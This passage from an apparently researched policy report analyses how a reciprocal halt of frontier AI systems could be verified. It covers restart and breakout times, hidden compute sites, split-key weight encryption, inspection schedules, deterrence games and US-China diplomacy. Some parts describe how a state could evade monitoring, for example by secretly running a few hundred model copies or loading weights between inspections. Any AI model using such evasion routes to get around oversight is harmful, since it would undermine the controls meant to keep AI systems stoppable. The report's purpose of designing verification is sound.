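| 1,070 | DeepSeek's service, February 2025 | About 920 billion tokens |
| 2,000 | Assumption by Cankaya and colleagues, 2026 | 1.7 trillion tokens |

If each AI agent writes 50 tokens a second continuously, the lowest figure would support 12,000 agents at once and the highest 400,000. The highest is probably unrealistic because agents often work through long documents, which takes more memory per task. But even 12,000 agents would be a large workforce for finding weaknesses in a rival's software or helping to build a stronger model.

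Newer chips may run models better than their H100-equivalent rating suggests, because the rating measures only raw calculation speed. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. On average, each H100-equivalent could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

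In May 2021 China began trying to shut down its entire bitcoin mining industry, in which specialised computers compete to solve numerical puzzles to win new bitcoin. Provinces ordered mines to close over the following weeks.

The Centre for Alternative Finance at the University of Cambridge estimates how much mining takes place in each country. Most miners work through pools, which combine their computing power and share the rewards. Several large pools gave the centre data on their members' locations, based on internet addresses. China's measured share of world mining was 44 percent in May 2021, zero in July and August, and about 22 percent in September, second only to the United States.

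The Cambridge researchers doubted that so much mining had restarted within a month. They thought many miners had probably never stopped, and had used foreign proxy services, which make a computer appear to be in another country, until they felt safe without them. They also doubted the large shares recorded for Germany and Ireland, where they knew of few big mines. The pools covered only part of the world's mining, and their members may not have been typical.

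Another measurement was harder to fake. Anyone can estimate the total computing power of all bitcoin miners from how quickly they solve the puzzles. That total fell by 38 percent in June, so many machines did stop. But if China had 44 percent of the total beforehand and miners elsewhere changed nothing, about a seventh of Chinese mining must have continued, making up roughly 10 percent of the reduced world total. This calculation is crude because miners elsewhere may have added or removed machines, but it suggests that the measurement of zero for China was wrong.

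The hidden mining may have drawn about 1.8 gigawatts, as much as 180 hidden sites of 10 megawatts each. This estimate assumes that the machines used 60 joules per trillion puzzle attempts, a plausible figure for that time, and China's share in September corresponded to about 30 million trillion attempts a second. The miners probably spread this load over many small sites, some with their own electricity. Inference can be spread out similarly, because copies of a model don't need to communicate with one another.

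A rival checking an AI halt would lack something the Cambridge researchers had when they tracked Bitcoin mining, which is a public measure of the world's total computation that falls when machines stop. Chinese miners also had to hide from their own government, which controlled the police and the power grid, whereas in a false AI halt the government itself might be hiding the machines.

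## How quickly could a halted system be running again?

A party that halts an AI system usually keeps both the weights and the chips, so it can start the system again. A rival has to consider both restart time, which runs from the decision to resume until the system is working, and breakout time, which runs from the decision to break the halt until the violator has gained a decisive advantage. A state might restart a model in ten minutes but need six months of the model's work to gain that advantage.

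Breakout time depends on what the violator's rival fears. If the fear is that the model can find weaknesses in the software that runs a power grid, a few days of secret use may be enough. If the fear is that it will help build a stronger successor, the violator probably needs months.

### From a cold building to a working model

An operator that closed only the public gateway and left the model loaded can restart the service by changing a setting. An operator that switched off the whole site has to restore power and cooling, test the machines, load the weights, and reconnect users and tools.

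Accidental outages give a rough idea of how long the first step takes. In August 2023 a power dip stopped some of the cooling at a Microsoft data center near Sydney, and staff switched off some of the servers to protect them. Most services were back after about 14 hours, but the last ones took more than four days.

Some machines will need repairs or fresh software. In June 2025 a routine update cut many of OpenAI's AI servers off from the network, and engineers had to reinstall the software on them. According to OpenAI, the worst disruption ended almost eight and a half hours after the update. But a violator doesn't have to wait for every machine. If 5,000 chips sit in 625 servers and 2 percent of the servers fail to start, the rest can still run about 306 of the 310 copies in the earlier example.

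The operator also needs the control software that assigns work to the machines. Willison's *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes how this software failed in most of OpenAI's large clusters in December 2024, and nearly all the company's services were down for four hours. Customers can take longer to reconnect. When Amazon's cloud service failed in October 2025, engineers fixed the original fault in about three hours, but services took about 15 hours to return to normal.

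Engineers spent much of these outages looking for the fault, which they wouldn't need to do in a planned restart. But a site that has been off for months may have more broken parts. A full restart from cold probably takes between a few hours and a few days. A secret restart could be quicker than a public one, because it doesn't need customer accounts, billing or spare capacity for millions of users.

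### Loading a terabyte-scale model

Engineers have measured the loading step much more precisely, because cloud companies lose money while a model starts up. In *FlashBoot*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed two existing loading programs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion weights that takes up 805 gigabytes on disk. On one server with four recent Nvidia chips, the programs took 73 and 117 seconds to move the model from the disk into the chips' memory.

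The server spends most of that time handling the weights as tens of thousands of separate pieces. Zhu and colleagues packed the weights into one continuous block, which the server can transfer at close to the full speed of its connections. When the block was already in the server's ordinary memory, loading took 2.1 seconds.

Besides loading the model's weights, a server must start its programs, set aside memory for users' conversations and compile the model's calculations into instructions for its chips before it can answer a request. For a small model with 7 billion weights, *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) measured a total startup time of 74.3 seconds, of which loading the weights took only 6.9 seconds and compilation 24.4. *Tangram* (2025) found instead that loading takes the largest share of the time and that loading time grows in proportion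 to the model's size. The results are compatible because the *Tangram* prototype had already shortened the other steps.

*InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured the whole process at about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion weights, 160 seconds for about 70 billion, and 300 seconds for more than 400 billion. The first copy of a terabyte-scale model could therefore be answering questions about five minutes after its server is ready.

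Restarting a fleet needn't take much longer than restarting one copy. Suppose the operator wants to restart all 310 copies of the one-terabyte model. If every group of servers still has the model file on its own disks, the groups can load it at the same time, and the fleet is ready in about five minutes.

If only one copy of the file survives, the operator can send it to a second group of servers, then use both groups to supply two more, and so on. The number of copies doubles each round, so nine rounds are enough. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabytes a second, each round takes 100 seconds and all nine take 15 minutes. Start-up takes another five minutes, so the fleet is running after 20 minutes.

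Modern clusters can do this much faster. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) reports about 390 gigabytes a second between servers. At that rate, the nine rounds would take 23 seconds. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports sending a trillion-weight model from 256 training chips to 128 inference chips in 1.3 seconds. So an operator that has stopped serving a model but still holds it on its training machines could move it back to the serving machines almost at once.

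### What dismantling bought in Iran and North Korea

Nuclear negotiators have used breakout time as a target, usually meaning the time a country needs to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, not counting the time needed to build the bomb. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, American officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The deal was meant to lengthen it to at least a year for a decade.

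Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran removed about two thirds of its roughly 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and stored them under international monitoring. It also cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300, mostly by shipping it to Russia. To produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb, it would have had to reinstall the machines and repeat much of the enrichment. But Iran kept its expertise and many of its machines. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official estimated that Iran could produce enough material for one bomb in about 12 days.

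North Korea shut down its plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon in July 2007 and began to disable it that November under American supervision. Workers removed fuel rods and cut cooling pipes, and in June 2008 they blew up the cooling tower. The United States wanted the work to take about a year to undo.

In April 2013 North Korea announced that it would restart the reactor. By late August satellite images showed steam, a sign that it was running again, with river water cooling it in place of the missing tower. That was about five months after the announcement, though preparations may have begun earlier. The neighbouring plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, seems to have restarted much faster. North Korea expelled the inspectors in April 2009 and said less than two weeks later that the plant was working.

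Dismantling delayed a restart in both countries because it removed physical material and equipment. Iran could no longer use the uranium that had gone to Russia, and new pipes take time to make and fit. Satellites may also detect some of that work. But a developer that hands over a disk of model weights may have kept an identical one. Restoring the model from the second disk takes minutes and looks like any other file transfer.

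Replacing a demolished data center would likely take months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, and that the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months. But a violator could run an already trained model without rebuilding, using a few hundred servers in any building that still has power.

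### Ways to slow a restart

Slowing down a restart also slows down the honest party's response. Suppose both sides need 30 days to reassemble their systems. The violator starts on day 0 and has its model running on day 30. Its rival notices on day 20, starts at once and has its own model running on day 50. The violator's head start is 20 days, the time the rival took to notice. If both sides could restart in an hour and the rival still took 20 days to notice, the head start would be the same.

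A slower restart helps mainly if the verifying side can see the restart work and so notice sooner, or if it can use the delay to apply pressure before the model is running.

Removing cables probably delays a restart by only days, because they are ordinary products and an operator can keep spares. Removing the chips is better, since lorries full of servers are hard to bring back unnoticed. The two sides could keep the chips in a store with two locks, preferably in a third country, because a state can break any lock on its own territory. If a crew can install 500 servers a day, 100,000 chips in eight-chip servers would take 25 days to put back, but the violator could have the 625 servers that run 310 copies ready on the second day.

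Encrypting the weights and splitting the key between the two sides would allow a quick restart, but only if both agreed. The halting party encrypts the weights, then picks a random number and subtracts it from the key, wrapping round at a fixed maximum. One side keeps the random number and the other keeps the result. Neither number reveals the key by itself, but adding them with the same wrapping recovers it.

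This gives the rival a veto over every restart, including one in response to the rival's own cheating. Giving a third party a share of the key could solve that problem. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each of three parties receives one point on the line. Drawing the line takes two points, so any two parties can recover the key together, but none can do so alone. If an inspectorate held the third point, it could help an honest party restart after its rival broke the agreement, but both sides would have to trust it not to help a cheat.

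Split keys protect only the encrypted file, so an unencrypted copy saved before the halt would still run. Both sides would therefore need to set up the scheme before the model first went into service.

If the halting party deleted every copy of the weights, it would have to train the model again, which could take months and more than 100,000 chips for a system like GPT-6 Astra. Nothing else on this list could delay a restart as long without destroying hardware. But a proof of secure erasure covers only the machines tested, so it can't rule out another copy elsewhere.

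Even a threat to destroy data centers wouldn't solve this. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* criticises a proposed American-Chinese pause that depends partly on such a threat and points out that the United States could copy its weights elsewhere before its data centers were destroyed.

### Is it worth giving up every chip?

Scher and colleagues considered a more drastic option for their draft treaty, in which countries would destroy existing AI chips and stop making new ones. A violator would then have to build up a chip industry first, which is slow and hard to hide. They say this might take a decade or more. They still don't think longer breakout times clearly justify shutting off all AI chips, because they believe inspectors can track the chips and check how they are used. Countries would also lose all the safe uses of AI.

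There is a good case against that judgement when the aim is to halt a running model. Scher and colleagues themselves say it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. Inspectors face the harder task if a model is already dangerous enough to halt, so the argument for keeping the chips is weaker.

Chips that stay in place can also make a later breakout faster. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* warns that computing power may build up during a pause like "dry tinder" and lead to faster and more dangerous progress afterwards. Scher and colleagues partly address this by letting the treaty's governing council limit how many chips countries make each year.

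Most halts seem to delay a restart too little to justify giving up the benefits of AI. Switching chips off without destroying them adds at most a few days. Destroying them would add years, but only if the verifier found nearly all of them. A state that had hidden 10,000 chips could still run its model within minutes, while its honest rival would have no chips left to respond with.

### How often a verifier has to look

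A verifier has to discover a violation early enough for its own side to respond. If breakout takes B days, investigating a suspicious finding takes A days and responding takes R days, the gap between inspections has to be shorter than B − A − R. The table uses assumed values.

| What the violator wants from the model | B | A + R | Longest gap between inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months of help with a stronger successor | 180 days | 45 days | 135 days |
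| A search for weaknesses in a rival's software | 10 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| One attack that takes a day | 1 day | 5 days | None is short enough |

This assumes that every inspection reveals any violation since the last one, as it might if the operator had to cut a seal to run the model. If a violation leaves no trace, inspectors have to arrive while it is going on. If visits are random and average m a day, the chance of at least one during a violation lasting v days is 1 − e^(−mv). Visits averaging one every 30 days have about a 10 percent chance of catching a three-day run. To reach 95 percent, inspectors would need to come about once a day on average.

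Restart time determines whether an operator can hide a violation between inspections. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared site from an international airport within 12 hours, and it requires an updated list of chips every 90 days. These rules would help catch an operator that moved its chips, but not one that loaded the model in five minutes and removed it when the inspectors landed, which is why the draft also requires continuous on-site monitoring.

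| State of the halted system | Rough restart time | Suitable monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Model loaded, public gateway closed | Seconds | Continuous records of the machines' work |
| Chips on, model unloaded | 5 to 20 minutes | The same, with memory wipes |
| Power off, cables sealed | Hours to days | A power alarm, and seal checks every few days |
| Chips in a joint store | Days for the first servers, weeks for all | An alarm on the store, and a count every few weeks |
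| Chips destroyed | Months or years | Checks on chip factories and new buildings |

The restart times are estimates from the cases above, and the last two columns apply only to declared chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a similar principle. It aims to detect within a month the loss of material that is nearly ready for a bomb, but allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which takes longer to turn into a weapon.

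A schedule that is adequate on the first day of a halt may become too slow later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause the development of stronger AI, one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to discover this and restart its own work before the follower catches up. The model concerns research, but the timing problem is the same for running systems.

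A follower that cheated at the start of the pause would need 12 months to overtake the leader. Because both countries keep adding chips, that time falls to 8.6 months one year into the pause and 5.7 months two years in. Noticing the cheating within ten months would therefore be fast enough at the start, but a year into the pause the follower would already be ahead by then.

Gan also estimates that, with the assumed costs and benefits, enough monitoring to give a 32 percent chance of discovery within the first 12-month window would make cheating unprofitable, because a follower that is caught loses what it would have gained from cooperating. But a country that cheated would still escape discovery 68 percent of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting that to 5 percent would take almost eight times as much monitoring, which is about four and a half times the most that either country would pay for.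 Even the lower level of monitoring stops being worth agreeing to after 18.9 months, when the follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months.

These dates are illustrations, not forecasts, and they assume that the leader can restart instantly. If the leader needed a month to restart, the limit of 6.9 months would rise to 7.9, and interpolating between Gan's figures suggests that the agreement would fail around month 15. A party that slows its own restart to reassure its rival therefore needs faster detection in return.

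## How good must the evidence be for a reciprocal halt to hold?

A government can never be certain that its rival has switched off an AI system. Before halting its own in return, it has to decide how much doubt it can accept. Arms-control negotiators use a standard called effective verification to make this decision.

### Finding what matters in time

While negotiating a treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the American diplomat Paul Nitze said the United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and "deny the other side the benefit" (quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*). The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) gives much the same standard and adds that a verifiable treaty contains interlocking rules that make cheating more complicated, more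 expensive or quicker to detect.

This definition tolerates small violations. If two countries have thousands of warheads each, ten hidden ones hardly change the balance, so inspectors don't have to find them. A halt on an AI system leaves less room for error, because a few hundred hidden copies might be enough to attack a rival's software, and a party that kept the weights could have those copies running within minutes. The two sides need to agree on how large a violation would matter. If only mass use would matter, a violator would need large data centers, which are fairly easy to find. If one copy on sixteen chips could do serious harm, no current verification method meets Nitze's standard.

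The standard also assumes that the honest side has a useful response. If it fears that its rival will gain an advantage, it can restart its own system. But if both sides stopped because the systems might escape their operators' control, restarting its own adds to the danger. The honest side would then have to make the violator stop, which is much harder. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), a treaty is effectively verifiable only if someone can detect a violation and reverse the damage in time.

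### When does cheating pay?

Verification can also deter violations. Suppose a party expects to gain G by secretly running the halted system, has a chance d of getting caught, and loses L if that happens. Cheating pays when

G > d × L

L covers everything the violator loses, including sanctions, lost trust and any part of the gain that its rival manages to cancel.

If a violator would gain 20 by cheating and face sanctions worth 30, its loss from being caught, L, is 50 when the rival detects the violation early enough to cancel the whole gain. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 20 ÷ 50, or 40 percent. If detection comes too late to cancel any of the gain, L falls to 30, and the chance of detection must be at least 67 percent to deter cheating. If the violator also expects only half the sanctions to materialise, L is 15, and cheating is worthwhile even when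 detection is certain.

The last case is realistic, and better sensors wouldn't fix it. Ifft, in a working paper on arms-control verification, considers the response to violations probably the weakest part of such regimes, and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

Short violations are harder to catch, so they are harder to deter. If the verifier has a 5 percent chance of noticing a violation in any month, one lasting a year has a 46 percent chance of discovery, above the 40 percent threshold. One lasting two months has a chance of just under 10 percent. Such checks could deter a long project to build a stronger model but not a short search for weaknesses in a rival's software.

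Inspections cost money and goodwill, so the verifier has a choice to make too. Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. Suppose an inspection costs the verifier 1 and has an 80 percent chance of catching a current violation, and catching one saves the verifier 50. If it never inspects, its rival will cheat. If it always inspects, its rival won't cheat and the verifier will be tempted to save the cost. With G at 20 and L at 50, neither side can improve its result when both of these hold:

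- The verifier inspects half the time, because 0.5 × 0.8 gives the 40 percent chance of detection at which cheating stops paying.
- The rival cheats 2.5 percent of the time, because 0.025 × 0.8 × 50 equals 1, the cost of an inspection.

In this game, heavier sanctions would let the verifier inspect less often, but the rival would still cheat 2.5 percent of the time. The verifier does better if it commits in advance to inspecting slightly more than half the time, whatever it expects to find, because the rival then always loses by cheating. This is a good reason to write a fixed rate of random inspections into the agreement instead of leaving the rate to each side's judgement.

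G, the gain from cheating, is the hardest number to estimate. *MAD problem*, an article on Chinese and American attitudes to AI, quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, telling the Wall Street Journal, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over". A government that believed this might set G at 1,000 in the example above. Even if its rival could cancel the whole gain and impose sanctions worth 30, it would expect to gain from cheating unless the chance of detection was above 97 percent.

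### Three clean reports

A verifier usually has several pieces of evidence, none of them conclusive. Suppose it initially sees a 20 percent chance that a halt is false, and each month it checks thermal images, electricity meters and signed reports from the chips. Each method gives a clean result 95 percent of the time if the halt is honest and 30 percent of the time if it is false.

If the three methods fail independently, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the halt is false after three clean results:

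(0.2 × 0.3³) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3³ + 0.8 × 0.95³) = 0.8 percent

All three methods cover only sites the verifier knows about, so a violator can defeat them together by running the model somewhere else. Suppose a quarter of violators do this, and the three methods then give the same results as they would during an honest halt. For each method's overall miss rate to stay the same, its chance of missing any other violation must be about 8 percent. A false halt then produces three clean results about 21 percent of the time, instead of 2.7 percent.

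| Evidence | Chance that the halt is false |
|---|---|
| None yet | 20% |
| One clean result | 7.3% |
| Three clean results, independent failures | 0.8% |
| Three clean results, shared failure at hidden sites | 5.9% |

Because all three methods would miss a hidden site, the second and third add almost nothing to the first. Repeating all three next month wouldn't help much either, since the site would still be hidden. The verifier would learn more from a source that can fail only for other reasons, such as an employee or a chip factory's sales records.

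Baker and colleagues describe their six approaches to verification as largely independent, and say a full version of each could verify compliance by itself. A whistleblower and a power meter may be independent, but the claim is less convincing for power meters and network taps, because inspectors can attach either only to chips they know about.

### How false alarms could end an honest halt

Each of the three methods also raises a false alarm against an honest party in 5 percent of months. If the errors are independent, at least one method does so in 14 percent of months, and an honest party has an 84 percent chance of setting off an alarm within a year. If two honest rivals check each other this way and either one restarts at the first alarm, their halt has only a 2.5 percent chance of lasting a year.

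The parties could agree to act only when two of the three methods raise an alarm in the same month. This would reduce an honest party's risk of setting off a response over a year from 84 percent to about 8 percent. It would also reduce the chance of catching a real violation in a given month from 97 percent to 78 percent, if the methods fail independently. For most halts this seems a good trade, except where a month is long enough for the violator to get what it wants.

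A single alarm is weak evidence. If one method raises an alarm and the other two do not, the verifier's suspicion in the example should rise only from 20 percent to 26 percent, which is enough to justify an investigation but not a restart.

Ifft points out that some treaty violations are mistakes by military commanders who don't know an agreement in detail. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties distinguishes these from a "material breach", which affects the purpose of the agreement. In a halt, a technician might switch on the wrong rack by mistake, but a ministry that secretly ran thousands of copies of an AI system would be committing a material breach. The two sides should agree on what counts as a material breach before the halt begins, because each will be tempted to define it in its own favour afterwards.

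A cheat could exploit this patience by dragging out every investigation. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that an AI agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. The agreement would also need deadlines for investigations.

### What inspectors might learn

More intrusive inspection would reduce both missed violations and false alarms, but it might endanger the inspected party. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. A state has to reveal enough to prove it is complying, but not so much that its rival can use the information against it, and sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions. They find evidence of the problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the arms race between the world wars, and in the Cold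 War.

Harack and colleagues call this trade-off the central political challenge for some AI agreements. A state that lets a rival inspect its data centers might expose its model weights, its customers' data or the work of its intelligence agencies. An inspector who learns how a network operates may also learn how to break into it.

Inspections are less likely to expose secrets when the halting party switches everything off, because the inspectors mainly need to know where the chips are and whether they have power. Even that information has military uses, since a rival could use a list of data centers to choose targets. The risk is much greater in a halt on one named model, because the inspectors have to learn something about the work that continues.

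*MAD problem* reports fears in China that American requests to share safety data are a trick to obtain Chinese technology. It cites Tong Zhao, an arms-control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, who says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. China signed a series of "unequal treaties" in the 19th century, and its officials are wary of another deal that might leave it permanently behind.

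Engineers have proposed ways to check the work without showing it to the inspectors. Harack and colleagues describe one design in which each data center contains simple devices that only record evidence of what the chips have done. Both countries also build or inspect a separate "mutually verified data center". Computers there could test the evidence and report only whether it meets the agreed rule, much as in the sealed room for recomputation described earlier.

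A mutually verified data center would confine the secrets to a smaller place, but they would still need protection. Its computers may need the weights of both models to check whether a permitted model descends from the halted one. The data center could then hold some of both countries' most valuable files, and each government would have to believe that the other couldn't copy them.

Baker and colleagues suggest other protections, including thorough checks on the taps and sensors. They also count their restriction to large-scale computing as a protection, because inspectors would leave smaller users alone. In a halt, though, this restriction would also exempt small violations.

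### Is verification good enough yet?

Harack and colleagues, who are among the more optimistic researchers, conclude that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology. They chose assumptions that make the task harder. For example, they assume that developers can train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that militaries will use AI for secret work that an agreement may have to cover.

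They are more cautious about a halt. Some of the agreements they rate as verifiable today involve pooling resources or sharing knowledge. A halt on a named model falls under rules on what data centers compute, and they rate whether those rules can be verified as "No" today and "Yes" after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verification of AI built into weapons. A halt that had to cover drones as well as data centers would therefore be much harder to check.

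Baker and colleagues reviewed earlier work, interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. But they think states could probably get around technical verification methods until researchers make substantial progress.

The two groups disagree less than their summaries suggest. Miles Brundage co-authored both reports, and neither describes a system that could verify today that a named model has been halted. The groups differ mainly in emphasis. Harack and colleagues stress what a few years of work could achieve, while Baker and colleagues stress how much of that work remains to be done.

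The more serious disagreement is about hidden chips. Both groups rely heavily on equipment in known data centers, but Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that anyone could rule out a concealed site with 10,000 chips or more. If they are right, better devices at declared sites would improve the evidence but still leave open the possibility of a hidden site that large.

Choussat and Khoja think even simple inspection would be quite effective. They compare an unapproved training run at an inspected site to a plane trying to take off from a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison suits a large run at a company full of inspectors, but it works less well for a few hundred servers in a warehouse, which would be harder to detect.

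Whether verification is good enough therefore depends on which violation the halt is meant to prevent. Existing methods may come close to the arms-control standard if the aim is to stop millions of people from using a dangerous model. They are probably far from that standard if the aim is to stop a state from running a few hundred copies, and five years of engineering may not be enough to reach it unless governments also trace the chips they have already lost track of.

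Politics also affects these judgements. The preface to Allan Krass's 1985 book *Verification: How Much Is Enough?* warns that people arguing about verification often have an unstated disagreement about whether arms control is desirable at all. Opponents of a halt can always ask for more certainty, and its keenest supporters may accept too little.

### A conditional offer from Anthropic

In June 2026 Anthropic made the clearest conditional offer so far from a leading developer. It said in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow or temporarily pause its development of frontier AI if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The offer depends on systems that would let developers confirm that others had stopped and that nobody was secretly racing ahead. Those systems don't exist yet, and Anthropic said it would help build them.

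This is a statement of what Anthropic expects to do, not a binding promise. It concerns the development of new models, and Anthropic didn't say that it would switch off the models it already runs. It also didn't say how strong the evidence would have to be, although it did say that a credible pause needs agreed conditions for starting and ending it, and someone to settle disputes.

Anthropic wrote that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that a developer who secretly continues could inherit the lead. The treaty Nitze worked on shows that rivals can build a verification system, but Anthropic pointed out that such systems and the trust behind them took decades to develop. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the proposal as an extremely complex arms control process.

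Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) questioned the motive, pointing out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing only days before its call for a pause, at a valuation close to $1 trillion. The timing shows how easily a rival can find another explanation for a call to stop, even if the offer is sincere.

Anthropic later slowed down without waiting for proof that anyone else had. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the initial training of a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. He called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The inspection-game condition helps explain why a company might do this alone but demand evidence before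 a longer pause, because a competitor's possible gain in six weeks is limited and Anthropic can end the delay at any time.

### Beijing and Washington

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, he described China as an authoritarian country that might misuse AI, but also urged Washington to seek international limits with Beijing. In response, the Chinese foreign ministry accused American AI executives of spreading "threat narratives" and provoking confrontation, according to the Russian news site The Insider, citing the Washington Post. A column in the state-owned Global Times called the proposal part of a cold-war playbook for holding China back. China's minister of state security complained that some countries used national security as an excuse to deny others advanced technology.

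Better verification alone wouldn't answer these objections, because Chinese officials were disputing the purpose of a slowdown as well as whether the Americans would keep to it. Even with perfect evidence that both sides had stopped, China might see little benefit in an agreement that froze an American lead.

The two governments have nevertheless kept talking. They held their first AI dialogue in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). After a summit later that month, they agreed to hold more talks on the technology's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence".

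On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

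Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what they would contain or when they would apply. The two countries were still competing, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that four days before Trump's announcement, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centers.

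At the start of December, the US and Chinese leaders were days away from their fourth meeting of the year. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that their militaries were still making slow progress on a memorandum on preventing accidents. An agreement to halt AI systems would require far more of both sides.

None of the commitments announced so far requires either country to switch off an AI system or to let the other verify a shutdown. In a future halt, though, if a satellite showed warm cooling units at a data center that was supposed to be off, the verifier could use the incident channel to ask for an explanation and an inspection before deciding whether to restart its own system.
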